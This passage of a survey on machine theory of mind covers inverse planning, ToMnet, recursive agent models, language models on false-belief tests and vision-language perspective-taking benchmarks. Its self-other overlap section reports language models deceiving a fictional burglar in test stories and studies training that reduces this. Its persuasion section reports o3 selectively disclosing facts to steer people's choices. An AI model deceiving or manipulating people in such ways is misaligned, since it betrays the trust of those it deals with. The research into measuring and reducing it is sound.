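Well-chosen experiments can expose some of these errors. If the delivery robot's owner swaps the charger and the cupboard and the cleaner still drifts to the same end, it wasn't going there for the charger. Baker and colleagues' third maze experiment similarly used new starting points to distinguish a deliberate stop from an accidental detour. Armstrong and Mindermann accept that observing a rational agent in enough environments would reveal everything about its goal that affects its choices. But more environments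 don't help distinguish the four explanations in the table. If the owner moves the charger, a cleaner that loves being charged and takes the best action will follow it, and so will a cleaner that hates being charged and takes the worst action.

### Predicting an agent with unknown beliefs

An observer who knows that an agent is rational and what its goal is may still be unable to predict what it will do in a new situation, because that also depends on its beliefs. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) calculates how much uncertainty remains.

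In one example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments and knows exactly how well each works for its present patients. Forty percent of these patients have good blood pressure. Treatment 1 helps all of that group, and treatment 0 helps half of it. The AI's next patients will all have good blood pressure because of a second drug. An observer still can't be sure that the AI will choose treatment 1 for them, because good blood pressure may only be a sign of something else that makes treatment 1 work, and the observer doesn't know what the AI believes about this.

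The past data settle the question only for the 40 percent of patients who already had good blood pressure. The AI may expect any result for the other 60 percent once the drug has changed their blood pressure. It must therefore expect treatment 1 to help between 40 and 100 percent of all patients, and treatment 0 to help between 20 and 80 percent. The AI could expect treatment 1 to be up to 80 percentage points better or up to 40 points worse, so the observer can't rule out either choice.

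Suppose that 80 percent of the original patients had good blood pressure. Treatment 1 would help between 80 and 100 percent, and treatment 0 between 40 and 60 percent. The AI must prefer treatment 1, whatever it believes about the other 20 percent. Predictions are therefore more reliable when the new situation resembles what the agent has already experienced.

These limits assume that the AI's beliefs about its present patients are exactly right. If those beliefs may be slightly wrong, the AI could consider treatment 1 up to 55 points worse, instead of 40. If the AI knows that something about blood pressure will be different but not what, the observer can't rule out any choice, however much past data there is. Bellot and colleagues also prove that an observer can't tell from behaviour whether an AI considers its decisions fair, meaning that a patient would have done equally well as a member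 of another group.

Added assumptions about what causes what also narrow the range, for example if the observer and the AI both know that no hidden factor affects both blood pressure and the result of treatment. Observing the AI in several environments helps too, especially if some include part of the planned change. Richens and colleagues went further by choosing goals that forced an agent to bet on what would happen, which revealed its beliefs about the environment. That works only for an agent that can pursue many different goals and lets the observer choose them, so someone who has only a record of past prescriptions can't do it.

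### Two mice that watch each other

The students in the food-truck study didn't know anyone was watching them. Two agents that watch each other are harder to model, because each one's behaviour depends on what it expects from the other. Rajcic and Søgaard illustrate this with two mice in a grid with cheese at one end. Neither mouse knows where it is, but each can smell the cheese and see which way the other goes.

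If the mice share the cheese, each can use the other's movements as extra evidence of where it is. If they compete, a mouse might walk away from the cheese to mislead its rival. So when mouse b sees mouse a go right, it has to judge whether a is following the smell, has a poor sense of smell or is bluffing. Suppose that, from what b smells, there is a 70 percent probability that the cheese is on the left, and that a's nose, if it works, is right 80 percent of the time.

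| What b assumes about a | Probability that the cheese is on the left after a goes right |
|---|---|
| It goes where it smells cheese | 37% |
| It can't smell | 70% |
| It smells the cheese and goes the other way | 90% |

The same move can thus persuade b to go right or make b more certain that it should go left. To decide how likely a bluff is, b must consider what a expects b to do, since a bluff works only on a mouse that would follow. But a's expectation depends on how a thinks b interprets a's moves. In a causal diagram, each mouse's decision would be a cause of the other's, forming a loop. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness uses diagrams that don't allow loops.

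One solution from game theory is for the observer to look for a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither mouse could do better by changing only its own. Rajcic and Søgaard point out that the computation grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. The method also requires assumptions about what the mice know about each other and whether they are competing.

Recursive models represent one agent's reasoning about others and limit how deep that reasoning goes. A level-0 mouse follows the smell and ignores the other mouse's reasoning. A level-1 mouse assumes that the other is at level 0, so it treats the other's moves as honest evidence about the smell. A level-2 mouse expects its rival to read its moves this way and may bluff, and a level-3 mouse expects the bluff. The observer in the food-truck study is at level 1, because it models a student who isn't modelling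 anyone.

The interactive POMDP formalizes this idea. An ordinary POMDP (partially observable Markov decision process) describes planning by an agent that can't see the whole state and assigns a probability to each possible state. An interactive POMDP adds the other agent to the state, so mouse b assigns probabilities to combinations of where the cheese is and what a is like, including a's beliefs and goals. After each move, b works out what every candidate version of a would have done and applies Bayes' rule. Then b updates the beliefs of each candidate, because a has also made new observations.

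The number of models grows quickly with the number of levels. If b considers ten candidate versions of a, and each of these considers ten versions of b, there are 100 models at the second level and 1,000 at the third. The number also grows over time. If a could have made any of three observations that b can't see at each step, each candidate can have three different beliefs after one step and 243 after five, so the ten candidates may become 2,430.

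Rajcic and Søgaard cite evidence that people stop after two or three levels of this kind of reasoning. Exact answers are unlikely because each level adds computation, but an agent can often manage with a shallow model. In the building task, Mangalindan and colleagues' robot predicted the person's moves from the person's possible pictures and what had happened so far, without separately estimating what the person believed about the robot's picture. That may be enough with a cooperative partner, but a rival who knew how the robot reasoned could mislead it with a few false moves.

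## Learned models of other agents: ToMnet and language models

In inverse planning, a programmer supplies the possible goals and the rule agents use to choose actions. An observer can instead learn both by watching many agents, or it can assume that others would do what it would do in their place. Language models have no special training in modelling agents, but they learn from text that includes many stories about people who don't know what the reader knows.

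### How ToMnet works

Rabinowitz, Perbet and colleagues (2018), in *Machine Theory of Mind*, trained an observer called ToMnet to predict what unfamiliar agents would do in small grid worlds. It consists of three neural networks that learn together:

- The character network turns each of an agent's past episodes into a vector and adds the vectors up. The sum describes what the agent is generally like.
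- The mental-state network takes this sum and what the agent has done so far in the current episode, and produces a second vector.
- The prediction network takes both vectors and the current state. It outputs the probability of each next action, the object the agent will probably end up taking, and the squares it will probably visit.

Training only improves the predictions. Nobody specifies which part of a vector should stand for a goal or a belief.

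In the simplest test, each agent chose among five actions with fixed probabilities. In one population, nearly every agent had a single favourite action, and in another the agents' choices were much more mixed. If an observer sees an agent step left once, then by Bayes' rule the probability that it will step left next time is 96 percent in the first population and 25 percent in the second. ToMnet learned to make roughly the correct prediction for the population it had trained on.

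The next agents each had their own preferences among four objects and walked to one of them. The team made a fifth of these agents very reluctant to walk. ToMnet predicted that an agent that had gone out of its way to reach an orange object would head for orange again from anywhere in a new grid, and that an agent that had taken the nearest object would probably take a nearby one again. ToMnet also sorted a group of agents without memory into two types that the researchers hadn't noticed, one that explored by following the wall on its left and one that followed the wall on its right.

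### An object that moves out of sight

Psychologists often test children's understanding of false beliefs with a story about two girls. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, and Anne moves the marble to a box. A child who understands that Sally has a false belief will predict that she will look in the basket when she returns.

Rabinowitz and colleagues built a version of the Sally-Anne test for agents that could see only two squares in each direction. An agent had to step on a marked square before taking its favourite object. When it did, the objects in the grid had a one in ten chance of swapping places. ToMnet's input covered the whole grid, so it included every swap.

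For the test, the team made an agent walk past its favourite object to the marked square. If the objects swapped places within its view, the agent became much less likely to turn back. If they swapped further away, it turned back as if nothing had happened. ToMnet predicted both patterns, although it didn't learn exactly how far the agents could see and also predicted a slight reaction to swaps outside their view.

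ToMnet made very similar predictions even when its training had included no swaps. Rabinowitz and colleagues found this the most surprising result. But the agents in training reacted to what was near them and went back for things they had passed, and an observer that had learned only these two habits might pass the test without representing beliefs. *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind* (Moore, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about the original story, which a child could solve with the rule that people look for things where they last saw them. The test does show that ToMnet can separate what an agent has had a chance to see from what ToMnet itself sees. A delivery robot needs this ability to predict that a cleaning robot will drive to a charger that no longer works.

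The team also trained agents to report where they thought each object was, and trained ToMnet to predict the reports. ToMnet learned to do this, but it needed the agents' reports during training, and the reports didn't cause the agents' actions. It also only observed the agents and didn't interact with them. *ToMCAT* (2025) extends the design to teams, with a single model that predicts several types of teammate from the viewpoints of several types of observer.

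### Separating beliefs from desires

ToMnet's vectors may contain information about both beliefs and goals, but they don't separate them, so it is hard to use ToMnet to predict what an agent would do if it believed something else. In *Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories*, Doering, Malladi and colleagues (2026) built a network to make such predictions. It observes simulated pedestrians who walk to one of 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat. Each pedestrian has fixed preferences and may wrongly believe that up to five places are closed.

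One part of the network estimates a pedestrian's preferences from ten past walks. Another compares those walks with five recent ones to estimate which places the pedestrian believes are closed. For example, someone who always went to the same café but has recently stopped may think it has closed. The last part predicts the destination from only these two estimates and the current walk.

Halfway through a walk, the network picked the right destination 36 percent of the time, compared with 35 percent for a Bayesian inverse planner that knew how the pedestrians choose their routes. By the end of the walk, the planner was right 93 percent of the time and the network 56 percent. When the pedestrians had new combinations of false beliefs, the network was right 34 percent of the time at the halfway point, compared with 28 percent for a similar network that learned from the same information but didn't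 have to base its prediction on the two estimates.

The team then edited the estimates. Replacing a pedestrian's preferences with a liking for one different category raised the predicted probability of that category by 34 percentage points on average. When the team edited a pedestrian's beliefs to mark the destination as closed, the predicted probability of that destination fell by only 1.5 points for familiar pedestrians and 2.4 points for new ones. It should have fallen to zero, because the simulated pedestrians never walk to a place they believe is closed. Removing the belief part changed the network's accuracy by no more than one point. The network therefore models what pedestrians want fairly well but makes little use of what they believe, probably because few of their beliefs are false.

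In a harder test, the team made the same change to the simulated pedestrian and let it choose again. The network's first choice matched the pedestrian's new destination in 6 to 22 percent of cases, depending on the type of edit and the setting. The network also has to learn from the pedestrians' true beliefs and preferences, which only a simulator can supply, whereas ToMnet can learn to predict actions from behaviour alone.

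### Using one's own policy as the model

An agent that knows how to pursue goals can use its own policy as a model of goal-directed behaviour. Similarly, according to simulation theory in psychology, we predict other people's behaviour by imagining what we would do in their place. Raileanu, Denton and colleagues (2018) turned this idea into a method called Self Other-Modeling in *Modeling Others using Oneself in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*.

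The agent's policy π(a | s, z_self, z_other) takes the state, the agent's own goal and a guess at the other agent's goal. When the other agent makes a move a′, the first agent runs the same policy from the other's position s′, with the two goals exchanged. It then adjusts its guess z to increase

log π(a′ | s′, z, z_self)

The agent looks for the goal that would have made it act as the other agent did. After each move, it makes ten small adjustments to its guess and uses the new guess to choose its own next action. This is a form of inverse planning in which the agent's own policy provides the likelihood.

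In the first of three games, two agents collect coins of three colours, and each has a secret colour. Both receive the reward

n₁² + n₂² − n₃²

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of coins collected in the two secret colours and n₃ is the number in the third colour. An agent that doesn't know its partner's colour can't tell helpful coins from harmful ones. Agents using Self Other-Modeling collected clearly more coins of their partner's colour than of the third colour. Other agents learned to predict their partner's next move, with about 50 percent accuracy, but still picked up equal numbers of both. Knowing something about what a partner would do next had not told them what it wanted.

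In the second game, two agents competed for scarce ingredients. Agents using Self Other-Modeling won 75 to 80 percent of games against agents that didn't infer goals, but lost clearly to an agent that was told its opponent's recipe. In the third game, one agent had to stand on a switch to hold a door open while the other walked through to its goal. The method had only a small advantage, because an agent couldn't interpret its partner's walk to a goal until it had learned to play that role itself. Across the three games, the agents settled on the right goal in about 60 to 80 percent of episodes.

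The method suits these games because both agents see the whole grid, draw their goals from the same list and learn in the same way. Two robots with different jobs would be a harder case. A delivery robot would not assume that a cleaning robot shares its current goal, but it could only attribute goals to the cleaner that it might have itself. If the cleaner stops in room 2 to mop, the delivery robot might conclude that the cleaner has come for the parcel, because that is the only reason the delivery robot would stop there.

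The delivery robot would also assume that the cleaner knows what it knows, because the method swaps the two agents' positions and goals but not their beliefs. If the robot knows a charger is dead, it would expect the cleaner to avoid that charger too. With enough examples, an observer like ToMnet could learn that cleaners mop and don't know about chargers they haven't seen. Raileanu and colleagues leave modeling agents that differ from the observer to future work.

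The two approaches can be combined. In *A Formal Definition and Meta-model for a Machine Theory of Mind*, Cuzzolin (2026) proposes that a machine should use its own thinking to simulate others when it has no evidence about them, and keep updating its models of them with experience. The delivery robot would then model the first cleaner it met as another delivery robot, and revise that model after watching the cleaner mop floors.

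### Training a model to treat others like itself

Self-other overlap training deliberately uses the similarity between self and other to make a model more honest. *Towards Safe and Honest AI Agents with Neural Self-Other Overlap* (Carauleanu, Vaiana and colleagues, 2024) takes the idea from research on empathy. Extremely altruistic people show more overlap than usual between their neural responses to themselves and to others in a brain region involved in empathy, while people with psychopathic traits show less overlap in response to pain.

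The team gave language models pairs of prompts that differed only in who was involved. In one, the model planned to steal an item and had to suggest a room to itself. In the other, a man called Bob planned the theft and the model had to suggest a room to him. Training reduced the mean squared difference between the model's activity in one layer on the two prompts. The training data included no examples of honest answers.

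In the main test, the model is in a house with a burglar named Bob. Both want to steal an expensive object, and only the model knows which room it is in. Bob asks the model where it is, and the answer counts as deceptive if it sends him to the room with a cheap object. The table gives the percentage of deceptive answers. The last two columns cover two other stories, a treasure hunt and an escape room. Before training, all three models deceived Bob at least 98 percent of the time in these stories.

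| Model | Before training | With a request to be honest | After training | Treasure hunt, after training | Escape room, after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 | 73.6 | 73.2 | 17.3 | 99.7 | 59.2 |
| Gemma-2-27B-it | 100 | 100 | 9.4 | 0 | 6.6 |
| CalmeRys-78B-Orpo-v0.1 | 100 | 100 | 2.7 | 0 | 0.5 |

The training lowered the two larger models' scores on a general test of ability by about 5 percent. It didn't make the models confuse themselves with Bob. When a model and Bob had seen an object in different places, two of the models still always correctly reported where Bob thought it was, and CalmeRys did so 95 percent of the time.

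*Artificial Empathy* (2026) objects that the method rests mainly on intuition and depends on finding the right representations of self and other in a model's activity. The results for Gemma give this objection some support. The team found no change in Gemma's average overlap in the first layers they examined, so they examined others and found an increase. Deception fell sharply, but it is unclear which change in the network caused this.

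In the burglar story, Bob has exactly the same goal as the model, so a model that answers as if it were advising itself will tell him the truth. The test can't distinguish this habit from honesty. If Bob were looking for the bathroom, a model with this habit would direct him to the jewels, much as the delivery robot treats everyone as if they were after its parcel. A more capable model might also learn to work around the training, since it could still distinguish itself from Bob.

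### Language models on false-belief tests

Michal Kosinski's *Evaluating large language models in theory of mind tasks* (2024) reports some of the first successes. To solve one of its 40 tasks, a model had to answer correctly on eight versions of a story, including versions in which the character's belief was true. GPT-3.5 models from November 2022 and March 2023 solved 20 percent of the tasks. The June 2023 version of GPT-4 solved 75 percent, about as many as six-year-old children.

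Tomer Ullman had already shown in February 2023 that such successes could be fragile. In one story, Sam finds a bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate" and can't see inside. Sam should believe it contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that answer. When Ullman made the bag transparent, GPT-3.5 still answered that Sam believed it was full of chocolate. In late 2024, a search program designed to find difficult stories brought GPT-4o's accuracy down to 9 percent on some types of story. According to Cuzzolin's overview, most researchers have reached sceptical conclusions about language models' theory of mind.

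Newer models have scored higher. In *Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation*, Slater, Mecattaf and colleagues (2026) asked models several questions about each story, such as where one person thinks another person believes an object is. On stories with false beliefs, four models from 2025 answered every question correctly 77 to 84 percent of the time. Two small models from 2024, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude 3.5 Haiku, did so 10 and 7 percent of the time. These stories were not selected for difficulty, so the scores don't show that the newer models would do well on stories found by the search that GPT-4o did poorly on.

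### How language models keep track of beliefs

To answer false-belief questions correctly, a model needs some way to keep a character's beliefs apart from the facts of the story. *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024) reports that simple probes can detect both in the activity of Mistral-7B. One probe detects whether a statement is true in the story, and another detects whether the main character believes it. Pushing the activity along the directions the probes found considerably changed the model's scores on false-belief questions. So these directions affect the answers, although they might also influence something more general, such as which of two possible answers the model is more likely to give.

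In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025), Nikhil Prakash and colleagues examined how Llama-3-70B-Instruct retrieves a character's belief. In their stories, two characters each fill a container with a drink. The model gives each character, container and drink an internal label based on its order of appearance, and stores the labels for each combination together. When a question names a character and a container, the model uses their labels to look back and find the right drink. If the story mentions that Bob can see Carla, the model creates another label linking the two. When the question is about Bob's beliefs, it uses this link to retrieve what Carla did.

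The team tested this account by copying labels from the model's run on one story into its run on another. The answer changed to the drink the copied labels pointed to. This is better causal evidence than researchers have for the map in GPT-OSS-20B, where copying activity in a single layer never changed the model's move. But the stories are very short and state who can see whom, so the model doesn't have to work that out.

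### Producing a belief through action

Answering questions about a story is different from using a model of other agents to achieve a goal. *Modeling the Mental World for Embodied AI* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) criticises existing tests for relying on fixed text and rarely involving live interaction. Slater and colleagues reversed the usual test by giving the model a list of beliefs that characters should end up with and letting it control events. It could send the characters in and out of rooms, move objects, put them in containers and change their properties. For instance, to make Sally wrongly believe that a marble is in the kitchen, the model could let her see it there, send her out and then move it.

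Some goals concerned beliefs about beliefs, and a task could combine up to three goals. The table compares how often each model succeeded on the 440 tasks that involved a false belief with how often it answered all the questions about a matching story.

| Model | Answered all questions | Produced all the beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 77% | 80% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 81% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 81% | 36% |
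| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84% | 34% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 10% | 0.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7% | 0% |

A model could thus be good at answering questions and much worse at acting. GPT-5 was the exception, and it also succeeded at 74 tasks after failing the matching questions. Only GPT-5 did better than the forty people who attempted the same tasks by dragging characters and objects around a screen. People performed more consistently than the models across settings such as a hotel, a hospital and a military base, which may mean that the models rely more on associations with particular words. True beliefs were easier for both people and models to produce than false ones.

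To do well on this test, a model must keep track of who has seen what, and often of what one character knows about another's beliefs. It doesn't need the rest of an agent model, because the characters have no goals and go wherever the model sends them. A model would also do well by applying the rule that people believe what they last saw. Slater and colleagues accept that their results don't show whether the models work the same way people do.

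### Persuasion without a model of the other mind

Moore and colleagues designed a game in which the persuader has to know what the other player, the target, believes and wants. There are three proposals, and each affects three things, such as the safety of AI and the speed of its development. The persuader knows all nine effects and wants the target to choose proposal A. The target knows only five of the effects and at first prefers C. It would switch to A if it learned two particular facts, but would choose B if it learned everything. So the persuader must reveal those two facts and withhold others.

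In half the games, the persuader could see the target's information and values. In the other half, these were hidden and the persuader had to ask about them or infer them. In the first experiment, the target was a program that answered questions truthfully, gave no other information and always made the best choice given the information it had. In the second, people played the target using values the team assigned them, and in the third they used their own. The persuaders were people and the April 2025 version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. The table shows how often the target chose A.

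| Target | People, hidden | o3, hidden | People, visible | o3, visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program | 29% | 6% | 22% | 65% |
| People with assigned values | 34% | 51% | 35% | 66% |
| People with their own values | 37% | 43% | 54% | 94% |

When the information was hidden, o3 did no better than a persuader that revealed six facts at random, which would win over the program about 7.5 percent of the time. It averaged 4.7 questions and 5.3 disclosures per game, while people averaged 6.1 questions and 2.5 disclosures. It could often work out what to reveal when shown the target's beliefs and values, but it failed to find them out and use them. Moore and colleagues interpret this as a lack of causal understanding of other minds. They also concede that o3 may have had trouble planning over several steps, or dealing with a partner that revealed so little.

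Against people, o3 succeeded without this skill. When the information was hidden in the second experiment, it asked only 0.4 questions per game. Its messages would have persuaded the program in only 2 percent of those games, and the same was true of the human persuaders' messages. The targets never chose a worse proposal than the program would have chosen on the same information, so they weren't simply making mistakes. They may have volunteered what they knew and wanted, or gone along with the persuader when doing so left them no worse off. In the third experiment, o3 may also have changed what people cared about.

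These later results come from few games, because the team excluded every game in which the target's first choice didn't fit its values. The 94 percent is 17 of 18 games. o3's advantage over people when the information was visible is fairly secure, since it appeared in all three experiments.

The two studies seem to conflict on whether language models can take another agent's mental states into account when planning. They tested different models, but the tasks also differed in what the model had to find out. GPT-5 directed every event itself, so it could work out each character's beliefs from what it had done. In the other study, o3 failed when the program's beliefs and values were hidden from it, and did much better when it could see them. People who want something from a language model usually reveal much about their beliefs and values in conversation, so a model may seldom need the skill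 that o3 lacked.

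## Working out what another agent sees: FlipSet and earlier experiments

To model another agent's beliefs, an observer first needs to know what that agent has seen. False-belief stories usually include this information by describing who is in the room. A robot with a camera has only its own view and must infer from it what another robot can see.

### Whether an object is visible and how it looks

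Psychologists distinguish two levels of visual perspective-taking. Level 1 is knowing whether someone can see an object, and Level 2 is knowing how the object looks from where they are. If two people face each other across a number painted on the floor, the one who sees a 6 needs only Level 1 to know that the other can see the number, but needs Level 2 to know that it looks like a 9 to them. *Visuospatial Perspective Taking in Multimodal Language Models* (Prunty, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides judgments about position in the same way. Judging whether something is in front of a person or behind them is Level 1, and judging whether it is on their left or right is Level 2.

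Suppose the delivery robot is at (0, 0) and faces north, while the cleaning robot is at (0, 4) and faces south. The first coordinate is metres east and the second is metres north. A parcel at (1, 2) is 2 metres ahead of the delivery robot and 1 metre to its right. To find out where the parcel is for the cleaner, the delivery robot first subtracts the cleaner's position:

(1, 2) − (0, 4) = (1, −2)

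The parcel is 1 metre east and 2 metres south of the cleaner. The delivery robot then rotates this result (x, y) to match the direction θ in which the cleaner faces, measured clockwise from north:

distance to the cleaner's right = x cos θ − y sin θ

distance ahead of the cleaner = x sin θ + y cos θ

South is 180°, where the cosine is −1 and the sine is 0, so the two distances are −1 and 2. The parcel is 2 metres ahead of the cleaner and 1 metre to its left.

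Level 1 needs only part of this. If the cleaner's camera covers everything in front of it, the cleaner can see the parcel when the distance ahead is positive and nothing blocks the view. A narrow screen at (0.5, 3) would hide the parcel from the cleaner but not from the delivery robot.

When two robots face each other, swapping left and right gives the same answer as the formula. But if the cleaner turns to face east, the parcel is 1 metre ahead of it and 2 metres to its right, while the swap would still put it on the left.

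### Robots that invented words for left and right

*Perspective Alignment in Spatial Language* (Steels and Loetzsch, 2008) showed, in an experiment with Sony's AIBO robot dogs, that robots may need this calculation to understand each other. Two robots watched a person push a ball with a stick. One then described the movement in words the robots had made up. The description succeeded if the other robot knew the words and they distinguished this movement from earlier ones. The software agents that controlled the robots played thousands of these games and gradually settled on a shared vocabulary.

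About 90 percent of descriptions succeeded when both agents shared a camera, but success stayed below 10 percent when each used its own camera and ignored the difference in viewpoint. A ball that rolls to one robot's left may roll to the other's right, so the agents kept hearing the same word for opposite movements.

Steels and Loetzsch then had each robot estimate where the other was and compute how the scene looked from there, using geometry supplied by the programmers. Success returned to about 90 percent, although the estimates were never quite accurate. The hearer still had to try both viewpoints to find out which one the speaker meant. In a last version, the agents also had to express the viewpoint, and they invented words for it. One agent used "votozu" for "from my own viewpoint". Hearers then needed far fewer extra calculations.

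### Food that a rival can see

An agent can also learn through rewards to consider what another agent sees. *Perspective Taking in Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Labash, Aru and colleagues, 2020) used a task based on experiments in which low-ranking chimpanzees got more food when a dominant chimpanzee couldn't see some of it. The simulated learner earned 1,000 points for eating food the dominant agent couldn't see and lost 1,000 for eating food it could see. There were no obstacles and the dominant agent saw everything in front of it, so the learner only had to work out whether the food was in front of the dominant agent or behind it.

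The team compared allocentric input, a map with fixed compass directions, with egocentric input, in which everything is relative to the learner. They first trained a network only to judge whether the dominant agent could see the food. The network was over 90 percent accurate after four passes through the training data with the map, but only about 83 percent accurate after twenty passes with egocentric input.

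A map made it easier to relate the rival to the food, but when the agent also had to walk to the food, egocentric input worked better, provided that the actions were egocentric too ("forward" rather than "north"). This agent took the food in 93 percent of the cases where it should have and left it alone in 99 percent of the cases where it should have. Agents with the other three combinations of input and actions didn't learn the task as well. If the food is straight ahead, "forward" is right whichever way the agent faces, but an agent that has to choose between north and east must also know its own heading, which the egocentric input didn't include.

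The food always started within the learner's view, so these agents never needed a map to find it. Labash and colleagues call their agents' ability "level 0" because the agents trained on this one task for thousands of episodes, while children and chimpanzees pass such tests without training.

### FlipSet

FlipSet tests Level 2 in vision-language models, which take images as well as text. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) introduced it in *Egocentric Bias in Vision-Language Models*. Each picture shows an upright white card printed with a few characters, such as "81", and a toy monkey sitting behind the card and facing its back. The model has to choose what the monkey sees. For "81", the options are "18", which counts as correct; "81", which is the camera's view; and two other numbers.

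The team tested 103 openly available models, including versions of LLaVA and Qwen2.5-VL. The models averaged 8.96 percent accuracy, compared with 25 percent for guessing, and the best model got 33.9 percent. They repeated the camera's view in 75.88 percent of their answers, and this error accounted for 83 percent of their mistakes. Reasoning step by step didn't remove this tendency.

To find out why, the team gave 24 of the models two simpler tasks with the same pictures.

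| Task | Average score |
|---|---|
| Recognise that the monkey's view differs from the camera's | 90.4% |
| Rotate the characters, with no question about the monkey | 26.1% |
| Choose what the monkey sees | 10.3% |

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models have both abilities but can't combine them. If they could, the third score should be about the product of the first two. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 100 percent on the first task and 50.5 percent on the second, so it should have scored about 50.5 percent on the third, but it scored 33.9 percent. Of the 24 models, 22 scored lower on the third task than the product of their first two scores.

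The averages don't support this conclusion very well, because 26.1 percent is about what guessing would give. A model that can't rotate characters will get about a quarter of the rotation questions right by luck. It will do worse on the monkey question if it tends to pick one particular wrong answer there, even if it can combine abilities. The argument is more convincing for the few models that could rotate characters, such as Qwen2.5-VL-72B.

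### What the monkey would really see

The card is upright, and what the monkey sees from behind it depends on the card. The answer key is based on the monkey seeing the characters turned by 180 degrees in the plane of the card, which would be right if the card lay flat between the monkey and the camera.

| Card | If the front reads "q" | If the front reads "pond" |
|---|---|---|
| Flat on the floor | b | puod |
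| Upright and see-through | p | bnoq |
| Upright, with the same print on both sides | q | pond |
| Upright, with print on the front only | nothing | nothing |

FlipSet counts only the answers in the first row as correct. One model answered "p" for a card showing "q" and got no credit, although a see-through card would show "p" from behind. A model that repeats the camera's view may be ignoring the monkey, or it may be assuming that the card has the same print on both sides. None of the answer options allowed for a card with a blank back.

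FlipSet therefore probably underestimates what these models understood, though it is hard to tell by how much. The same problem might also explain part of the gap between rotating the characters and choosing what the monkey sees, since a model that understood the scene would have a reason to reject the rotated string. The rotation task should not have this problem, and most of these models seem to have been bad at rotating text, judging by their scores on it.

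### Angles between 0 and 180 degrees

Prunty and colleagues avoided the difficulty by putting the symbols on the floor. Their pictures show a room from above, with a person who may face any direction and a number or letter nearby. They tested four OpenAI models, including the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini. The table gives the percentage of correct answers by the angle between the person's view and the model's.

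| Model and question | 0–45° | 45–90° | 90–135° | 135–180° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini: can the person see the symbol? | 99 | 81 | 83 | 98 |
| o4-mini: which symbol does the person see? | 45 | 28 | 32 | 57 |
| GPT-4o-mini: which symbol does the person see? | 82 | 51 | 21 | 7 |
| o3: which symbol is on the person's left (or right)? | 77 | 52 | 27 | 31 |

GPT-4o-mini mostly seems to have reported how the symbol looked in the picture, which works only when the two views are similar. On the same question, o4-mini did best when the person faced the opposite way. Prunty and colleagues suggest that the reasoning models rely on simple rules, such as swapping left and right or turning a 6 into a 9. Such rules fail at intermediate angles, as the swap did when the cleaning robot turned east. The last question in the table required a model to find the symbol on the correct side and work out how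 it looked. Even o3 did poorly on it once the views differed by more than 90 degrees.

### Knowing what someone sees and acting on it

A model may represent what another person can see without using that information. In the Director Task, a director stands across from the participant and asks for an object, such as "the largest block". A partition hides the largest block from the director, so the director must mean the largest one they can see. Adults sometimes reach for the hidden block anyway. The task tests Level 1 perspective-taking and its use in conversation, because the participant has to work out which blocks the director can see but not how they look from the director's side.

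In *Cross-Task Dissociation in Frontier Vision-Language Model Theory of Mind*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave nine models twelve scenes of this kind and didn't let them reason before answering. The models correctly reported which blocks the director could see 71.3 percent of the time, but chose the right block to move only 12 percent. Seven of them, including GPT-5.5, never chose the right block, while Gemini 3.0 Pro always did. When the prompt asked first what the director could see and then which block to move, the average rate of correct moves rose to 59.3 percent.

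The same question had the opposite effect in a later experiment. Guo, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Asking What a Director Sees Can Change What Vision-Language Models Choose*, tested models on 160 scenes and let them reason. Without the extra question, GPT-5.5 chose the right block 92.9 percent of the time. Asking first what the director could see made six GPT models choose the hidden block 12 to 88 percentage points more often, although their reports of what the director saw were mostly correct.

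Guo and colleagues think that answering a question about the director's view changes how a model interprets the request, so that "Which number will you move?" may seem to be about the model's own view. A question about the number of blocks had little effect on the GPT models. Asking which block the director meant, instead of which one the model would move, removed most of the effect in the three GPT models tested this way. In 318 of 334 cases where another model, Qwen3.8-27B, chose the hidden block, its written reasoning included a remark that the director couldn't see it.

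The team then added a sentence saying that the director didn't know about the hidden block and referred only to visible ones. After that, the models gave a correct report but still chose the hidden block in fewer than 1 percent of replies. The human version of the task makes this rule clear from the start. So some of the models' apparent failures to use another's perspective were probably reasonable readings of an ambiguous instruction. The two experiments differ in too many ways to show why the same question helped in one and hurt in the other.

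GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the second experiment, chose the hidden block in only 2 of 800 replies, even when the prompt asked about the director's view first.

### Supplying the change of coordinates

A program can rotate a scene for models that have difficulty doing so themselves. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built such a program in *Allocentric Perceiver*. It uses existing vision software to estimate the 3D positions of objects in a photograph and the direction the relevant person or object faces. It then performs the same subtraction and rotation as in the parcel example and gives the model the new coordinates as text, without the photograph.

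Using the new coordinates raised four models' scores on questions about another viewpoint by 8 to 11 percentage points. GPT-4o rose from 39.8 to 50.8 percent, compared with 34 percent for guessing. On yes-or-no questions about what was on an object's left, all four had scored below the 50 percent expected from guessing, which suggests that they often answered from the camera's viewpoint. With the new coordinates, they scored between 51 and 67 percent.

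The arithmetic is exact, so the remaining mistakes probably come mostly from the estimates that go into it. If the delivery robot misjudged the cleaner's direction by 30 degrees, it could place the parcel on the wrong side.

Xiao, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *LeRF*, instead trained a model to draw arrows on the picture showing another person's front, left and up directions, and to reason from the marked picture. When they altered the arrows, the model's performance fell, so it was using them. Zhang, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Camera Pose from Perspective Descriptions for Spatial Reasoning*, had a model convert a description such as "sit on the sofa behind the black table" into a camera position and generate a picture from that position. On their own test, this raised Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score from 71 to 80 percent.

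Newer models still make mistakes of this kind. In one example from *Humanity's Sixth Sense* (2026), GPT-6 Astra had to work out from a picture whom a child would face after turning 90 degrees to the right. It answered that the child would face a woman's left side, but the child would not have faced her at all. This is one selected failure, so it doesn't show how common such mistakes are.

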